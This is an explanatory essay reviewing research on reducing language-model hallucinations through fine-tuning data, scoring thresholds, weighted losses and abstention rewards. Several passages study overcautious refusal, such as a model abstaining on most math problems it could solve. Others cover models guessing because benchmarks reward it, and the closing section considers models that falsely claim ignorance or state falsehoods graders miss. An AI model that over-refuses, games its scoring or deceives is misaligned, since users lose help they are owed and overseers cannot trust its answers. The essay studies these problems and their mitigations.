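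In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) separated missing facts from unreliable recall by generating 170 answers to each question with Google's PaLM 2-S. They varied the worked examples in the prompt and used both greedy decoding and sampling. For 36% of the questions, no answer was right. For another 24%, greedy decoding was right every time. For the remaining 40%, some answers were right, but greedy decoding was not always right. For example, greedy decoding gave Scott McGrew's job as film director or actor, but some of the samples correctly gave it as journalist.

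A weight or a cost function can help with questions the model sometimes gets right, because the right answer already has some probability that training can raise. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model only on facts it always got right and another only on facts it sometimes got right. On new questions that the model sometimes got right before fine-tuning, the first copy scored 60.1% and the second 69.9%. But if the model never learned a fact, weighting its own outputs cannot supply it. Developers can then add the fact to the training data or train the model to abstain. If the model gives false answers because a score rewards guessing, they can change the score.

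### New facts can damage old ones

If a model lacks an important fact, the obvious remedy is to put the fact in the fine-tuning data and weight it heavily. Gekhman and colleagues found that adding new facts has a cost. They fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, tested it on other questions, and fitted this formula to the results:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

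K is the share of the dataset that consists of known facts the model has fitted, and U is the equivalent share for unknown facts. If half the dataset is known and half unknown, fitting only the known half (K = 0.5, U = 0) gives a predicted accuracy of about 40.6%. Fitting both halves (K = 0.5, U = 0.5) lowers it to 36.4%. Fitting unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

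The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. When the researchers stopped training early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the original model had reliably answered. When they trained it until it had fitted every new fact, it correctly answered 55.8% of them.

Stopping early works because the model fits unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Weighting unknown facts heavily would weaken this protection. If developers multiply the loss on a new drug interaction by five, the model will fit it sooner, and the damage to other facts will probably start sooner. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test weights, so this is an inference from their results.

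In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open-weight models. In their main example, accuracy on old facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. Without new facts in the training data, accuracy on old facts stayed at about 96%.

Gekhman and colleagues had suspected that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points when the invented names were made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", but never by more than 4 points when the names were random codes. A general habit of answering without basis should have done similar damage in both cases, so the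 main problem seems to be interference between similar names.

Giving some facts extra weight in training is a concern in medicine because many drugs have similar names. In Kaplan and colleagues' simplified model of memory, a training step on a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to the learning rate and to how similarly the network represents the two names. A weight of five acts like a learning rate five times as high for that example. Extra weight on a new drug would therefore do the most damage to facts about drugs with similar names, and those mix-ups are also the hardest for a reader to notice.

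Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2 by penalizing the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly as many new facts. With ordinary instruction data, the same penalty cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. Developers could combine the penalty with severity weights, though neither study tried this.

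Another option is to teach the model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". A model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right. A model trained on the altered data answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and right answers from 43 to about 36. Weighting the original answers could not have taught the model to abstain, since none of them was "I don't know".

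### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open-weight model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers argue that such guesses persist after fine-tuning because of how developers score models. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know", however unlikely the guess is to be right. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

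"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a graded scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer with some false statements. Developers who optimize models for such tests may encourage guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

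p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19 | −4 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

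### Raising the threshold with the stakes

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces the same principle to a rule that Chow published in 1970. If a wrong answer loses λ points, a rational agent should answer when its probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Substituting t/(1 − t) for λ gives a threshold of t again.

Under Chow's rule, a program picks the option with the lowest expected penalty, and abstaining is one of the options. Suppose a right answer has no penalty, abstaining has a penalty of a, and a wrong answer has a penalty of c. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for answering is (1 − p)c, so answering is better when p is above 1 − a/c. In the prescription example, asking someone to check the dose had a penalty of 1 and wrongly printing 50 mg had a penalty of 10, so a program should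 print 50 mg only if that dose is more than 90% likely to be right. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 2, the threshold would be 50%.

The threshold could rise with the stakes, but somebody has to set it. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They suggest stating the threshold in the prompt instead, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. For example, a hospital could set it at 0.99 and a pub quiz at 0. A single model could then perform best at every threshold by becoming more cautious as the threshold rises.

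*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture Kalai gave in March 2026, argues that penalties should depend on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, so a mistake about an elevator's capacity should lose more points than one about an acronym. Context matters too, because a wrong birthday is usually harmless but could be dangerous if hospital staff use it to confirm a patient's treatment. In a test the notes describe, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more often when the prompt said that abstaining would earn partial credit.

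A threshold is set for each question, not each answer, so it can't penalize a terrible answer more than a bad one. If the right dose is 15 mg, answers of 16 mg and 150 mg lose the same number of points. Context weights have the same limitation, but unlike them, a threshold changes the ideal model by changing when that model should abstain.

### Measuring how often a model guesses

One way to measure guessing is to take the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculate how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The number of wrong answers a user sees depends on both this rate and how many questions the model answers correctly. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 60% of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and gives wrong answers to 5% of the rest. The first gives 18 wrong answers and the second gives 3, but the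 second leaves 57 questions unanswered. The rate also counts a wrong film title as much as a wrong drug dose.

### Weighted losses aimed at false statements

Some researchers have tried to reduce false statements by changing the fine-tuning loss. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, split training answers into small factual claims and gave each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1, which was higher if its claims had weak support. If a sentence relied on a riskier one, it took the higher score. For tokens that stated a fact, they added this term to the ordinary log loss:

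extra loss = −risk × log(1 − p(reference token))

The log loss raises the reference token's probability, and the extra term counteracts this more strongly as the model becomes more confident. Xu and colleagues apply the term only when the reference token is the model's top choice and would remain so after the intended reduction. The removed probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. The model becomes less confident in a doubtful claim but doesn't learn what to say instead.

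Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the average score on three factual tests rose by 0.48 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.75 for Qwen3-8B and 1.44 for Llama 3.1 8B. The average on four tests of general ability also rose. The Qwen3-4B factual gain, which came with a weight of 0.1 on the extra term, may be noise. With weights of 0.01 and 0.5, the model did slightly worse on the factual tests than with ordinary fine-tuning, and with a weight of 1 it did slightly better. All three of these weights also lowered its general ability.

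Xu and colleagues compared their method with NOVA, which removes training examples that are unfamiliar to the model, an approach Gekhman's results would support. NOVA raised the factual average for the two Qwen models by 0.34 and 1.91 points but lowered it for Llama by 4.32. Avoiding unfamiliar facts evidently isn't a reliable solution by itself.

PRISM weights claims by how doubtful they are, and its tests measure how many answers are right or whether a passage supports what the model wrote. A doubtful publication date gets the same weight as an equally doubtful dose. The gains could therefore have come entirely from facts where mistakes are harmless.

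In *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026) weighted words by how much they depended on a picture. To measure this, they gave a vision-language model each training image and a copy almost hidden by visual noise, then compared the probability of every word in the response. On a dataset of 23,000 examples, extra weight on the words that depended on the picture increased hallucinations. Hallucinations fell when the extra weight went instead to words that became more probable when the picture was obscured, most of which don't name objects.

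On a larger dataset, this second kind of weighting lowered the share of LLaVA's descriptions with an invented object from 57.0% to 48.8%. The share of real objects that the model mentioned fell only from 78.7% to 77.6%, and the descriptions were nearly as long as before. But weighting the picture-dependent words also lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object, to 52.2%. Removing a random tenth of the training data, without any weighting, lowered it to 52.8%, so about half of the improvement may have nothing to do with which words got more weight. Shen and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and their main measure counts an invented cup on a table the same as an invented pedestrian in front of a car.

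### Rewards for abstaining

Preference fine-tuning can also target factual accuracy. In 2023, Tian and colleagues automatically built DPO preference pairs, favoring answers whose claims were better supported by reference articles or by the model's own confidence. This removed the need for human raters, who often miss factual errors, but it weighted all unsupported claims equally.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B when it could read retrieved documents.

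| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Preference fine-tuning | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| "I don't know" as the reference for unknown facts | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, TruthRL reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

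Supervised fine-tuning and the right-or-wrong reward both nearly eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the TruthRL reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the number of wrong answers. Averaged over four sets of questions, accuracy fell by more, from 52.2% to 44.4%, and wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

Supervised training on "I don't know" can make a model abstain on questions it could have answered, even in subjects the training didn't cover. On a test of school mathematics, the trained model abstained on 91.3% of problems and got 2.4% right, though the original model had solved 83.0%. A model trained with the TruthRL reward solved 84.6%. Reinforcement learning probably does better because it grades the model's current answers, so it can discourage abstention on questions the model can answer.

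Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. If abstaining earns r points and an answer has probability p of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is greater than r, or p is above (1 + r)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The last two columns below show the trained models' scores per 100 questions, with 1 point for a right answer and a deduction of either 1 or 3 for a wrong one.

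| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Score, deducting 1 | Score, deducting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that rewarding abstention makes the model abstain too much. That is true if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If it does three times as much harm, the most cautious model is best. Avoiding 3.6 more wrong answers means losing 6.1 right ones, which isn't worth it for trivia but could be for questions about drug interactions. Whether a model abstains too much depends on the stakes, so one scoring rule isn't enough to judge it.

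*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers with little loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But papers still commonly criticize earlier methods for making models refuse too often, as *KARL* (2026) does.

Several newer methods adjust to the difficulty of each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information, and gives a larger reward for refusing questions that the model was less likely to get right before this stage of training. It also adjusts the reward if the model starts refusing too much or too little. *TIAR* (2026) adapts to difficulty too, and doesn't use hand-set risk levels. This may make training more stable, but it doesn't account for how much harm a wrong answer would do. Under Chow's rule, the probability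 of being right already reflects difficulty, and the penalty should reflect the harm of being wrong, so equally difficult questions about a football match and a drug overdose should have different thresholds.

### When a penalty silences the model

A large penalty for wrong answers may also lead a model to stop answering altogether, as Che and colleagues show. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and declining to answer scores 0. A model that is right 80% of the time would average −1 point per question if it answered everything, so training pushes it to answer less. Ideally it would still answer the questions on which it is 95% likely to be right, since each of those has an expected score of half a point.

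In their simplified model, the probability of answering is σ(v), where v is a score that training adjusts and σ is the logistic function. The effect of the reward on v is proportional to σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is multiplied by the same factor, so it weakens as the model stops answering, which is when it should pull the model back. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1 towards 0, so a developer watching it would think training was going well.

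The collapse requires different questions to share some of the parameters that control abstention. If each question had its own v, questions on which answering loses points couldn't make the model abstain on the others. Language models do share parameters, and in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training stopped the model from answering questions that it could still solve within ten steps. But the collapse doesn't always happen. In Wei and colleagues' experiments without retrieved documents, a Qwen model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got only 35.3% of the CRAG questions right, so answering everything would have lost points. After training with the TruthRL reward, the model still answered about a third of the questions, and about three-quarters of those answers were right.

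GRPO can also erase the difference between large and small penalties. It subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that seven of eight sampled responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer. The wrong answer's adjusted reward is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 25. If the single answer is right, it gets +√7. Once answers become rare, severity costs would therefore have no effect, because the model is trained as if the penalty were 1, with a threshold of 50%.

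Che and colleagues recommend keeping abstention out of training. Their model always gives an answer and a confidence level. Training rewards correct answers and uses the Brier score to evaluate the confidence level. After training, the system abstains if the confidence is below a threshold chosen for the application. In their experiments, this method improved accuracy and calibration and increased the share of questions answered. It follows Elkan's advice to apply costs only at the final decision.

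### Ignorance and deception

All of these penalties depend only on what the model outputs. A model that lacks a fact receives the same penalty for a false sentence as a model that has learned the fact but outputs the same sentence. Kaplan and colleagues mention earlier findings that models sometimes give a wrong answer even though their internal activations contain the right one. That may be a failure of recall rather than deception, but the penalty is the same in either case.

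Under the TruthRL reward, "I don't know" earns 0 whether or not the model could have answered, so a model that falsely claims ignorance loses only the point it would have earned for a correct answer. A falsehood that the grader misses can earn the full reward. To distinguish ignorance from deception, researchers need evidence beyond the answer, such as repeated sampling under different prompts or measurements of the model's activations.

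### Fewer errors or less harmful ones?

Gekhman, Kaplan, Xu, Shen, Wei and their colleagues all measured how many errors remained after training, but none graded how much harm those errors could do. Xiao and colleagues' work on severity-weighted DPO is a rare exception, in which average severity fell less than the number of errors did.

A lower error rate may not mean fewer dangerous errors, because abstention mainly removes answers that a model is unsure of. In Wei and colleagues' main result, wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per 100 questions. Suppose two of the original 43.5 were dangerous, and the model was confident in both because its training text had repeated them. The model could still give both answers after training, and dangerous errors would rise from about 5% to 10% of all errors. Encouragingly, wrong answers became rarer even when the model was confident, but Wei and colleagues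 didn't check which of those answers could have hurt someone.

Checking would not be very expensive. These benchmarks already mark each answer as right or wrong, so researchers could label the questions where a mistake would be dangerous and have experts grade only the wrong answers to those questions.
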